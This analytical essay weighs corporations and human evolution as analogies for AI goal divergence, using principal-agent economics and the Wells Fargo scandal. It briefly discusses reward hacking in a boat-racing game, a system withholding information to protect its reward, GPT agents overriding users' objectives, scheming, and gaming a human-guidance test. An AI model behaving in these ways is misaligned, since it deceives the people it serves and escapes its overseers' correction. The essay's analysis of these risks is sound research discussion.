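In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang, another science fiction writer, asks why technologists worry about an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. He thinks they are describing their own companies. Such an AI would lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea. People who run companies presumably have this ability, but Chiang argues that capitalism does not reward them for using it. He worries much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

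The comparison with corporations is a weak argument against worrying about AI. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody concludes that we will never have fusion power. If companies do behave like badly designed AI systems, there is reason to worry about both. The analogy is more useful for explaining how a sensible target leads to bad behaviour, which economists have studied for decades.

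### Hidden effort and missing terms

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does.

Suppose a shopkeeper hires a salesman for a day. If he works hard, he has an 80% chance of making a $300 sale. If he idles, the chance is 40%. Hard work costs him effort that he values at $20. The shopkeeper cannot watch him, and a day without a sale does not prove that he was idle. A fixed wage gives him no reason to make the effort. A bonus of B dollars for a sale does so if

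0.8 × B − 20 > 0.4 × B

which means that B must be more than 50. With a bonus just above $50, he expects to earn about $40 for effort that costs him $20. The extra $20 is an agency rent, the price the shopkeeper pays for being unable to see what he does. She still gains, because his effort adds $120 to her expected sales. She could avoid paying the rent by selling him the day's takings in advance for a fixed sum, and his interests would then match hers exactly. But he would need the money to buy them and a willingness to risk losing it.

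*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this branch of economics to AI. In theory, a principal could solve the problem with a complete contract, which states the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Just twenty yes-or-no circumstances make more than a million combinations. People fail to foresee some situations, find others too expensive to write down, and leave out others because a court could not verify them. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

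The rule that scores an AI system's behaviour has gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

Economists have also studied jobs in which only some of the work is easy to measure. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. Mechanics who earn a bonus for each completed repair have a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. In such cases the best contract may reward the measurable work only weakly, or pay a flat salary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might likewise need a smaller reward for speed than its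 designers could give it, because courtesy to other drivers is hard to score.

Contracts between people work fairly well because laws and customs fill their gaps. A woman paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, although her contract does not mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will have to learn to predict what a community would condemn, and to treat that condemnation as a reason not to act. Today's language models can predict condemnation quite well, but it is harder to establish whether they give it weight when a reward favors the condemned action.

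### The Wells Fargo accounts

The American bank Wells Fargo said in 2012 that it started with what the customer needed. Its branches measured how many products they sold, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. According to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned from outside lawyers, a banker in early 2012 could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for about nine qualifying sales a day, or $800 for thirteen. Staff who missed their targets risked poor reviews, and many feared for their jobs.

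Some of them opened accounts that customers did not need or had never agreed to. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts. An internal investigator counted 63 cases of staff manipulating sales figures in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Managers set targets above the previous year's sales, which already included many junk accounts, so staff had to open even more of them to keep up.

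The bank had noticed the problem by 2002 and started to track the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. The share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It was a reasonable measure of quality until managers attached rewards to it. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if their district's share fell below 85%, and some bankers got credit for a sale only if the account had money in it. Employees began to move customers' money into new accounts without permission. Accountants later identified about 1.5 million accounts that staff might have opened and funded this way between 2011 and 2015. Other employees entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not ask customers whether they were satisfied.

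The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practice in 2013. In 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay regulators $185 million over as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts (Los Angeles Times, *Wells Fargo sales practices report*). By then it had dismissed about 5,300 people. It abolished the sales targets that September, and in 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

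Scandals are a biased sample because bonus schemes that work are rarely investigated at length. The case shows how a target can defeat its own purpose, but not how often this happens.

### Early trouble, slow correction

If corporations are the right model, an agent starts to diverge from its intended goal as soon as someone attaches a reward to an imperfect measure, whereas in Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast it must become powerful first. Some of the damage is visible from the start, and law, competition and the people inside the organisation limit its extent.

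Wells Fargo fits most of this, but the limits took a long time to work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the bank admitted that top managers of its retail division knew about the misconduct as early as 2002. Several regional managers complained that the targets led employees to sell products customers neither needed nor used. Senior managers took the complaints for haggling over targets. In 2013, executives learned that the bank had dismissed about 1% of the division's staff for such violations. They took this as proof that nearly everyone else was honest, although the figure counted only the employees the bank had caught.

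Stross is also unsure how well outside limits on corporations work. Regulation gave cars seat belts and crumple zones, but regulators often come from the industry they oversee and may favour it. Laws can also come too late, as with a European rule on website cookies that appeared in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. He expects this delay to matter more with AI because the technology changes faster. Competition can help, since customers may leave a dishonest bank, but Stross says it also forces companies to put revenue first.

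Unlike human evolution, the corporate cases mostly involve a gap between intention and reward, which Hubinger and colleagues distinguish from goal divergence in the strict sense. Wells Fargo's bankers did what their employer rewarded, and the fault lay in the reward. The bankers did have aims of their own, such as keeping their jobs, but they brought these to the bank with them. The case is therefore good evidence that a chatbot rewarded for users' approval may learn to flatter them, but poor evidence that training would give it an unrelated aim that nobody rewarded.

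Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system starts with no private interests, because its designers choose its goal. But once it pursues a faulty reward, it has something to lose if the designers correct the fault. A sufficiently capable system might then withhold information to keep its reward unchanged.

### Employees who can refuse

Yudkowsky's reply to the analogy, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, first compares the abilities of the two. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have chosen its best player, but thousands of colleagues would hardly have improved that person's moves. Boeing's engineers, however, can design a far better airliner together than any of them could alone, because they can work on separate parts. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* places companies closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls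 collective superintelligence, as opposed to a mind that is faster or better than a human one. Hiring more people does not make any of them think faster, whereas an AI system might run much faster than a person, rewrite its own algorithms and work with copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

Another part of the reply is that companies are run by people with motives of their own. Tobacco companies have done enormous harm, but the people who ran them would have refused to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. An executive may turn down a profitable crime, such as having a rival's chief executive murdered, because they would personally risk prison while much of the benefit would go to the company. Companies also face governments and other companies whose staff are just as clever and think just as fast. A superintelligent AI might face no such equals and might contain nobody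 with a reason to refuse.

Yudkowsky's objection to drawing comfort from the corporate record is strong. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* responds to the AI researcher Katja Grace's argument that the record is a reason to doubt the case for AI risk. It says the governments of the United States and China would be a better test because they are far more powerful than any company. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to governments, because they consist of people who hold them back and so cannot show what a system without such people would do.

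His objection weakens the pessimistic use of the analogy much less. Wells Fargo's staff knew that customers did not want secret accounts, and thousands of them opened such accounts anyway. Shared human values may stop a company from killing its customers and still be a weak check on small harms spread over many people. An AI system without those values would lack that check, though it would also lack the fear of losing its job, which many of the bankers said had driven them.

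### Clever agents in economic theory

Paul Christiano has also described a slower kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems pursue things that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes, and these gradually diverge from what people want. Some of the systems seek influence, and eventually people lose control. Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano is forecasting extreme agency failure, and that economists who study such failures have not found that cleverer agents cause more trouble. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the resulting rents are modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers would be worse off choosing cleverer ones.

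For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson searched at length and talked to specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Almost all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the accident Yudkowsky fears, in which a system finds a disastrous option its developers never considered. A few models drop this assumption, but their conclusions follow so directly from the modeller's other assumptions that we learn little from them. Small changes in a model's set-up also change its results a great deal, so a finding about salesmen may not apply to AI systems.

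Agency rents are also too narrow a measure. If an agent spends ordinary wages on a gun and shoots the principal, the principal loses much more than the rent. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his forecast requires only ordinary rents, which AI systems would save up and later use against people.

The models also generally assume that courts enforce contracts. *And the AI would have got away with it too*, a reply to Hanson by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. On this view, losses stay modest only while institutions can detect and punish betrayal. Carlier and Davidson think this matters less while AI systems are about as clever as people, partly because users would stop relying on agents they could not hold to an agreement.

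Hanson replied to Carlier and Davidson that the same complaint applies to any theory, since all theories rest on assumptions, and that those who think AI is a special case should have to show why. That is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore the research. But if economists have hardly studied principals who are less clever than their agents, their failure to find a problem there is weak evidence that none exists. Carlier and Davidson want new models to fill the gap. Rents might rise as AI systems' work becomes harder to check, or fall because copying software is cheap and the copies compete. Carlier and Davidson also suggest studying cases in which rulers were killed by their own guards, which more closely match the situation of a principal who cannot overpower its agent.

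Phelps and Ranson apply the framework to language models. They point out that the company that trains a model and the person who uses it may want different things. A model can therefore follow its training faithfully and still work against its user. In their 2023 experiment, which used a simple online shopping task, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the objectives of the person they were acting for.

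*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the comparison to AI agents that delegate to other AI agents, which may know things the delegating agent does not. The paper treats scheming, an agent's secret pursuit of its own goals, as a standard case of hidden information and conflicting interests. It argues that economists who study mechanism design, the design of rules for people with private information, had already defined what AI researchers now call "deferred subversion".

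Economists also offer remedies. One is to look for behaviour that is worse for an untrustworthy agent than for a trustworthy one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that asking for human guidance might be such a signal, since a system whose aims differ from ours loses more each time a person overrules it. They acknowledge that a clever system could get around this test by asking often about matters where it already agrees with people and never about the rest.

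## Whether and when humans diverged from genetic fitness

Outsiders could tell that Wells Fargo had gone wrong because the bank had put its purpose in writing. Natural selection has no stated purpose, so whether humans count as a failure depends on the standard one chooses. People who argue about this use at least five, often without saying which.

| Standard | How humans do | When a gap appears |
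|---|---|---|
| What each person aims at | Hardly anyone aims at fitness | From the beginning |
| Behaviour in the ancestral environment | Well, as far as anyone can tell | No clear gap |
| Present birth rates | Far fewer children than people could have | Mostly in the last two centuries |
| Total population | Extremely well | None so far |
| The likely far future | Depends on what counts as a gene | Unknown |

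### What people would refuse

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares, writing as So8res, uses two imaginary offers to test whether people aim for genetic fitness. The first would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and would adjust something else if the change made you less attractive to partners. The second would kill you now and use your atoms to build a being that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Almost everyone would refuse both, whereas an agent that pursued fitness would accept the first and consider the second about the best offer it could ever get.

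Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how agents that cared only about fitness would behave. They would not have sex using birth control. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family's resources, and then kill herself.

Sperm banks pay men to father children they don't have to raise. According to press reports quoted in *ethical sperm donation*, an average donor at Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank, can assume he has fathered 25 children, about eleven times as many as the average woman now has. Another donor knew of 70, and his total had apparently passed 200 by 2013. If men pursued genetic fitness, they would pay to donate.

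Martin Randall, in a comment on Soares's essay, pointed out that sperm banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants. If 5% are accepted and each has 25 children, the average applicant has 1.25 children. That is far fewer than 25, but still a lot for filling in a form and making some visits. Another commenter, Shoshannah Tekofsky, knows people who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind, though she agrees that they are a small minority.

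Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that people do not pursue fitness. He also makes a stronger claim, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. People do care about having children, which is close to caring about fitness. But Soares thinks that similar goals lead to different outcomes when a powerful agent pursues one of them hard. For example, parents would still love children who moved their minds into computers and left their genomes behind. The imaginary offers support the first claim well, but they don't show how bad the future would be if an AI valued something close to goodness.

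### Eight billion humans

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that the right test is not what individuals aim for but the species' score, which he takes to be something like the number of copies of human genes. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. Cannell adds that if evolution had failed, with intelligence tending to stop animals reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants that then died out, but they have found none.

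The absence of ruins is weak evidence, because we would also find none if animals hardly ever became intelligent enough to build cities. Cannell himself notes that nobody would be here to discuss it if our ancestors had failed in this way.

A bigger difficulty is that natural selection does not favour large populations as such. *Evolving to Extinction*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, calls it a very common misconception that evolution works for the good of the species. What selection increases is a gene's share of the population. Suppose that two surviving offspring per parent keep a population steady, and that a new gene always gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers. Suppose also that the gene harms everyone as it spreads, and halves everybody's offspring once all of them carry it:

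when the gene is rare: carriers 2.2, non-carriers 2.0

when it is nearly universal: carriers 1.1, non-carriers 1.0

Carriers do better at every stage, so the gene takes over, and the population then shrinks by 45% a generation.

Something like this happens in plants. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water. Trees therefore replace bushes, but they use so much energy growing trunks that each one produces less fruit than a bush did.

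A commenter named TekhneMakre made this objection, and Cannell replied that groups and species also compete, which limits the spread of harmful genes. The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where TekhneMakre maintained that selection within the human lineage accounts for nearly all of the design of human brains. If so, the number of humans is the wrong measure of whether humans are aligned with evolution.

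A species' numbers are also a poor guide to its members' aims. One of Cannell's readers suggested total body mass as a measure of success and noted that cattle beat humans on it. Cattle do so because people breed them for food, which doesn't show that cows are good at pursuing fitness. Similarly, people developed vaccines and better farming because they disliked disease and hunger, and more of their children survived as a result. TekhneMakre argues that technology of this sort is useful for almost any goal, so we can infer little from the extra gene copies about which goal people have.

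TekhneMakre also calls the growth temporary and admits to hoping for an end to the era in which life consists of copying DNA. Cannell objects that this argument assumes the disaster it is supposed to prove, and that only what has already happened counts as evidence. His objection holds for forecasts of extinction, but we can already observe what people say they want, and many would leave DNA behind if they could keep everything else they value.

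Cannell's standard does count against the version of the argument in which human history shows divergence ending in catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, and human intelligence has so far multiplied human genes. Cannell accepts that this is reassuring about AI only in a world with many AI systems of comparable power, whose differences average out. A single AI that took over would be more like a medieval person who gained control of the world by magic. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that such a person's world would still score reasonably well on fitness, which he thinks leaves a high risk of doom. Averaging also works only if the systems err in different directions, which copies of a single model are unlikely to do.

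During the dialogue, TekhneMakre gave up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, arguing that evolution has no preferences about the future to be misaligned with. TekhneMakre replaced it with "selection-misalignment", which means goal divergence without assuming that the selecting process wants anything. This version does not depend on how many humans there are.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

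Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI and human motivation, denies that fitness was ever the target. His argument starts with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, each with two copies of a gene for colour. Of these 200 copies, 120 are the light variant and 80 the dark one. The breeder chooses the 80 moths that look palest, and each of them contributes 100 egg or sperm cells to the next generation. A variant's fitness is the number of copies it leaves divided by the number it started with:

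light: 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5

The light variant rises from 60% of the total to 67.5%. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness. The breeder was aiming at pale moths, and the two fitness figures measure how strongly the breeding favoured each variant. The calculation is the same if birds select the moths instead, by eating the ones they can see.

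The traits that selection favours also change. Dark moths became common in England when factories blackened the cities, and pale ones became common again when the air got cleaner. In some bacteria, the favoured traits change in a cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills its rivals until every survivor has the antidote, and making the poison then wastes energy. Once the bacteria stop making the poison, making the antidote wastes energy too, and when they have lost the antidote, a poison-making strain can invade again.

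On this view, selection gave people desires for things like sex, children and making art, along with ways of weighing those desires that respond to circumstances. People still have these desires. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which all but 22% of respondents had children or wanted them. Forager families tend to be small and farming families large, because children are a burden to foragers and useful to farmers, so the modern preference for small families may come from the same way of weighing desires, applied in a rich society. Sotala concludes that human history is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI will keep the goals it was trained on. Developers can reward the same thing throughout training, which natural selection never did.

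The strongest reply in the comments is that much of this is true but doesn't matter. An AI system that learns the board game Go by playing against itself also faces changing demands, since a tactic that wins early on stops winning once its opponents learn to counter it. The argument from evolution requires only drives abstract enough to leave the choice of action to reasoning, not a single, fixed target. Curiosity and the fear of death are abstract in this way, whereas the drive to blink determines the action almost completely. People with much the same drives as their ancestors, who could not eradicate any disease, eradicated smallpox using vaccines and international organisations that selection had never had the chance to favour or reject.

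Sotala answers that the ancestors would have understood. Someone who had lost a child to smallpox would have cheered, and if an AI extended its drives to new situations in that way, we would probably be pleased. This answer is good but incomplete, because the ancestors would approve on the basis of drives they shared with us. Whether we would approve of what an AI does with new powers depends on whether its drives already resemble ours, and the smallpox case is not evidence that they do.

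Another commenter returned to sperm banks. People can already work out that donating would multiply their descendants, without generations of selection to teach them. Sotala replied that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection could not have made men want to use them. This explains why men stay away, but it does not show that their aims match fitness. An AI's developers might find a similar explanation of its behaviour equally unhelpful.

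Sotala accepts a weak form of the argument, that an agent's behaviour may diverge by an unknown amount from what training favoured once its surroundings change. He rejects a strong form, that the human record shows this divergence will be catastrophic. His case also counts against the idea that an agent develops new and alien desires when it becomes intelligent, because the desires in the human example are old and what has changed is mostly people's ability to act on them.

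### Molecules, traits and the far future

*The evolution argument sucks* objects that people who say humans do not care about their genes often have the wrong kind of gene in mind. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a working product. A Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. If selection favoured copies of the molecule, animals would gain by storing several spare genomes in every cell, which would take few resources. Animals do not do this, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. Selection instead favours the spread of inherited traits.

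The essay judges humans "somewhat" aligned with the spread of their genes because most people would like there to be plenty of future people who resemble them. It also argues that a stronger urge to reproduce probably would not have produced more humans, since our other interests led to industry and a population boom. A reader replied that nobody can measure this. We can measure the number of babies, which is far above what chance would produce and far below what people could have.

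The distinction between the two kinds of gene is correct, and it weakens Soares's example of children who leave their genomes behind. If they kept all their inherited traits in some other material and could pass them on, selection in the Mendelian sense could continue. But the distinction doesn't weaken the sperm bank example, because a donor's children inherit his traits as well as his DNA. People also don't value relatives in the proportions that inclusive fitness requires. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece carries a quarter of an aunt's or uncle's, so an agent that pursued inclusive fitness would value two extra nieces as much as one extra child, and few aunts and uncles do. The essay accepts that a selection process can produce agents with other goals, but says that evolution can show little more than this.

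The evolutionary record may not be able to show whether humans will diverge from genetic fitness in the far future. One of Cannell's critics observed in the comments on his essay that the history of life so far is what we would expect from a process that rewarded copies of DNA, but also from one that rewarded any material with the same function. People who moved into computers would have zero fitness by the first measure and might have very high fitness by the second. All past organisms used ordinary genetic material, so the past favours neither reading, as with the mazes in which every door was red.

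Katja Grace takes the broad reading furthest and asks whether humans have really abandoned natural selection. She argues that selection favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, and that genes are only one example. She says humans may one day spread to other galaxies, which would be a huge success by that standard, but that they are not trying especially hard and could well destroy themselves first.

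One reply is that surviving and expanding help with nearly any goal, so a species may last for a billion years even if its members aren't trying to spread their genes. Similarly, an AI system that outlived the people who made it would pass Grace's test even if it didn't have the goals they intended.

### Old aims and late consequences

Yudkowsky thinks that humans had not yet diverged from reproductive fitness when farming arrived, and that they did so only with a late burst of technology that included contraception. This is a claim about the results of human behavior. About people's aims, he writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, which implies that none of our ancestors could have been aiming at it. Pope agrees that our ancestors lacked the concept, and he thinks this explains the human outcome without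 offering any lesson for AI.

Ignorance of genetics probably doesn't fully explain why most people haven't pursued fitness above everything else. James Payor, commenting on Soares's essay, suggested that ancestral humans did have some sense of the number of their descendants and the power of their family. Cannell mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply. A person who wanted as many surviving grandchildren as possible, above everything else, would have come very close to pursuing fitness without knowing any biology. Some people may have lived like that, but most seem to have wanted grandchildren along with comfort, status, company and much else, and to have traded these against one another.

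Methods of limiting births are much older than the modern fall in fertility. Cannell says that devices resembling condoms go back at least 5,000 years and that several ancient civilisations used contraception. He guesses that humans have known about herbal methods since the beginning. Sotala points to infanticide, which some modern hunter-gatherers practise, including by neglect. A critic replied that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy.

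Having fewer babies does not always reduce genetic fitness. A forager who can carry and feed only one small child may leave more descendants by raising that child than by trying to raise two and losing both. Early methods of limiting family size are evidence that people controlled how many children they had, but not that they left fewer surviving descendants than they could have.

Human behaviour has diverged from genetic fitness on a large scale only in the last two centuries or so. Birth rates in some countries had been falling for decades before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, and the world average has more than halved since 1950. Most children now survive, and many parents who stop at one or two could afford to raise several more, so they have fewer children than genetic fitness would require.

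The two histories are therefore compatible. People's aims never matched fitness, but the mismatch had little effect on the number of descendants until people had new options and new reasons to use them. This counts against any version of the argument in which an agent starts with the right goal and loses it when it becomes clever. It is consistent with the version that Yudkowsky and Soares need for their prediction about AI, in which the agent has the wrong goal from the start but its behaviour shows this only later.

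The gap may also close again. Tekofsky argues that sex drive was once enough to produce children, but that selection now favours people who want children for their own sake, so their descendants will eventually predominate. Another commenter agreed about the long run but noted that the argument does not apply to people alive now. Social change may also be too fast for genes to catch up. Even if they did, selection would gradually replace people who do not want many children with the descendants of people who do, without correcting anyone's aims. Developers could correct AI systems in the same way only while they could still replace them.

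## How far a single case can shift belief

Humans are only one species, but if their aims have never matched genetic fitness, that one case refutes the claim that agents always end up pursuing what they were selected or rewarded for.

The human case probably also refutes the opposite extreme, that a learning process can never produce an agent that wants what the process rewarded. A critic commenting on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that, among billions of people, somebody almost certainly understands inclusive genetic fitness and wants to maximise it. But the critic will not estimate how often a process without special precautions would fail catastrophically until someone describes the learning algorithm. The critic guesses about 50% for the kind of AI they expect, but does not base that guess on evolution.

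The human example has an advantage over simpler ones because people can know what fitness is and still ignore it. When a small trained program pursues the wrong thing, a doubter can argue that it was too stupid to understand its reward.

One case can also suggest a mechanism. A reader of *The evolution argument sucks* describes an argument that does not mention evolution. When an optimiser adjusts a very complicated system until it gets good results, nobody can tell from the results how the system gets them, or safely infer how it will behave elsewhere. This reader treats evolution as evidence for the argument, perhaps the main evidence. Researchers can look for the same mechanism in AI systems, and what they find there may soon matter more than the original case.

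### Bismuth and wax

A few samples are sometimes enough to support a general conclusion. The philosopher John Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) compares two inferences of the same form. One is from some samples of bismuth melting at 271°C to all bismuth doing so, and the other is from some samples of wax melting at 91°C to all wax doing so. Chemists trust the first after testing a few samples, but the second could easily be wrong. John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain this difference "has solved the problem of induction".

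Norton argues that no general rule of reasoning explains why we can generalize from a sample of bismuth but not from a sample of wax. The inference about bismuth is justified because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. There is no similar fact about wax, since "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

How much one species can show about goal divergence therefore depends on whether the processes that shape agents by their results are alike in the ways that matter. Nobody has established that they are. But suppose, for the sake of argument, that each such process has the same unknown chance of producing an agent that diverges. Statisticians often represent a person's initial beliefs about a rate like this with a Beta distribution, which has two numbers, a and b. They work like a tally of imaginary past cases, a that diverged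 and b that did not. After n real cases, of which s diverged,

expected rate = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

Someone who thinks every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely has a = 1 and b = 1, and so starts with an expected rate of 1/2. After one divergence it becomes

(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1) = 2/3

This is Laplace's rule of succession. A sceptic with a = 1 and b = 9 starts at 0.10, and the same observation gives

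(1 + 1) / (1 + 9 + 1) ≈ 0.18

Both starting points are illustrative. The sceptic would have to see eight divergences in a row to reach 50%, by which time the first person would be at 90%. The figure of 2/3 is also imprecise. After one divergence, the first person should still see a 25% chance that the true rate is below one half, and a 90% chance that it is between 22% and 97%.

With so little data, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel calls human evolution "a single datapoint" that differs from AI in many important ways, and notes that people start with very different estimates of the risk. Some ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, which suggests that they start near 50% and expect evidence to lower their estimate. Others, including bgarfinkel, start low and expect to be given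 reasons to go higher. Those estimates are about catastrophe rather than divergence, but the same problem arises. Evidence too weak to alarm a sceptic is also too weak to reassure someone already worried, and bgarfinkel thinks it would be hard to become confident that the risk is small even if it is.

### An outcome that both hypotheses predict

We can also compare two hypotheses about AI instead of estimating a rate. The first is that goal divergence is hard to avoid even for careful developers, and the second is that ordinary care prevents it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the human outcome under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. It measures how far the outcome should shift belief between them. The numbers below are again illustrative.

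Suppose the first hypothesis gives the human outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3. The likelihood ratio is

0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3

Someone who thought the two equally likely should now favour the first by 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

The weak point is the 0.3. Care can prevent divergence only if somebody takes it, and natural selection took none. Paul Christiano has made this argument, comparing evolution to training an AI with existing methods and no effort at all to prevent failures in new conditions. Developers who were trying would at least train the system in situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different actions, or where nobody seems to be watching. If Christiano is right, people would probably have turned out much as they did even in a world where ordinary care works. The second hypothesis should then give the human outcome a probability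 of perhaps 0.8, and the ratio becomes

0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125

Even odds now become only 53%.

Norton discusses a related idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. If a lamp doesn't work, replacing the bulb is a good test of whether a burnt-out bulb is the cause, because a new bulb would rarely fix any other fault. Human evolution is not a severe test of the claim that careful developers will fail. A company that took great care and still failed would provide a much better test.

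The 0.8 is debatable. Our ancestors lived through many climates and ways of life, so if varied training is part of ordinary care, natural selection supplied some of that care by accident and 0.8 is a little high. The 53% is not reassuring, because it leaves people roughly where they started. Even if ordinary care would prevent divergence, companies in a hurry might not take it.

### How many cases there are

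*Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the blogger dynomight, seeks more cases than a sample of one by dividing reproduction into seven smaller aims, taken from a list that the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues published in 2010. It scores each aim out of 10 for how strongly modern people still pursue it compared with their ancestors.

| Aim | Score |
|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
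| Avoiding violence and accidents | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Raising children | 7 |

The average is 8.2. The blogger made the scores up, and admits it, but expects other people's scores to be fairly high as well.

Counting each of the seven aims as a separate case can reverse the answer, even though the facts about people stay the same. By Laplace's rule, one species that diverged from fitness gives an expected divergence rate of 67%. Seven aims with no divergences give 1/9, or 11%. If the two lowest-scoring aims, friendship and parenting, count as divergences, the rate is 3/9, or 33%.

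As dynomight acknowledges, natural selection never rewarded these aims separately. A person who was good at making attractive people laugh but had no children, and did nothing for relatives, passed on no genes. It is also easy to choose the aims after seeing what people do. People love watching short videos on their phones, but nobody would say evolution had succeeded at making humans who watch short videos. Dynomight therefore includes only lasting aims that helped our ancestors reproduce. An aim that people do not pursue may never have mattered to reproduction, so dynomight treats successes as evidence but infers little from failures. That is reasonable for any single aim, but a tally that records mainly successes will tend to look encouraging.

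We could also count every animal with a brain, which adds a huge number of species over more than 500 million years. As far as anyone knows, none of them aims at genetic fitness itself, yet their behaviour usually serves it well in the surroundings they evolved in. Unfamiliar surroundings can cause failures much like ours. One of dynomight's readers mentions birds that ignore their own eggs to look after giant fake ones. Examples like this suggest that divergence is not unique to humans.

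But related cases carry less information than their number suggests. If n cases each have a correlation of r with every other, they are worth about as much for estimating an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, which is again only an illustration, the seven aims are worth 1.75 independent cases, and a million species would still be worth slightly less than two. The aims belong to people with almost the same genes, who all met the modern world at about the same time. Species have ancestors in common.

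Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, face this problem when they ask how easily evolution can produce intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have all since developed impressive abilities, including tool use, separately from our line. These successes may not be fully independent, because the common ancestor may have had some lucky feature that all of them needed. Eyes, for example, developed in many lines of animals, but they all use opsins, proteins that the common ancestor already had. The same could be true of goals, if all these animals inherited a similar way of learning from reward.

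Natural selection also produced every one of these animals, so adding more animals can show how reliably natural selection leads to divergence, but not whether gradient descent does the same. Similarly, measuring the same candle a thousand times would establish its melting point precisely but leave the melting points of other waxes uncertain.

### What a surviving species can observe

Our existence may not show that intelligence evolves easily, because only planets where it evolved have anyone to ask the question. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that human-level intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. In either case, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it.

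They were writing about ability rather than goals, but a similar bias affects the claim that human intelligence has turned out well for human genes. As Cannell noted, a species that had failed in this way would not be around to discuss it. Imagine 100 planets that each produce an intelligent species. If severe divergence is common, 90 of these species die out before they can ask about it. If it is rare, only 10 do. Either way, all the surviving species have a history without such a disaster.

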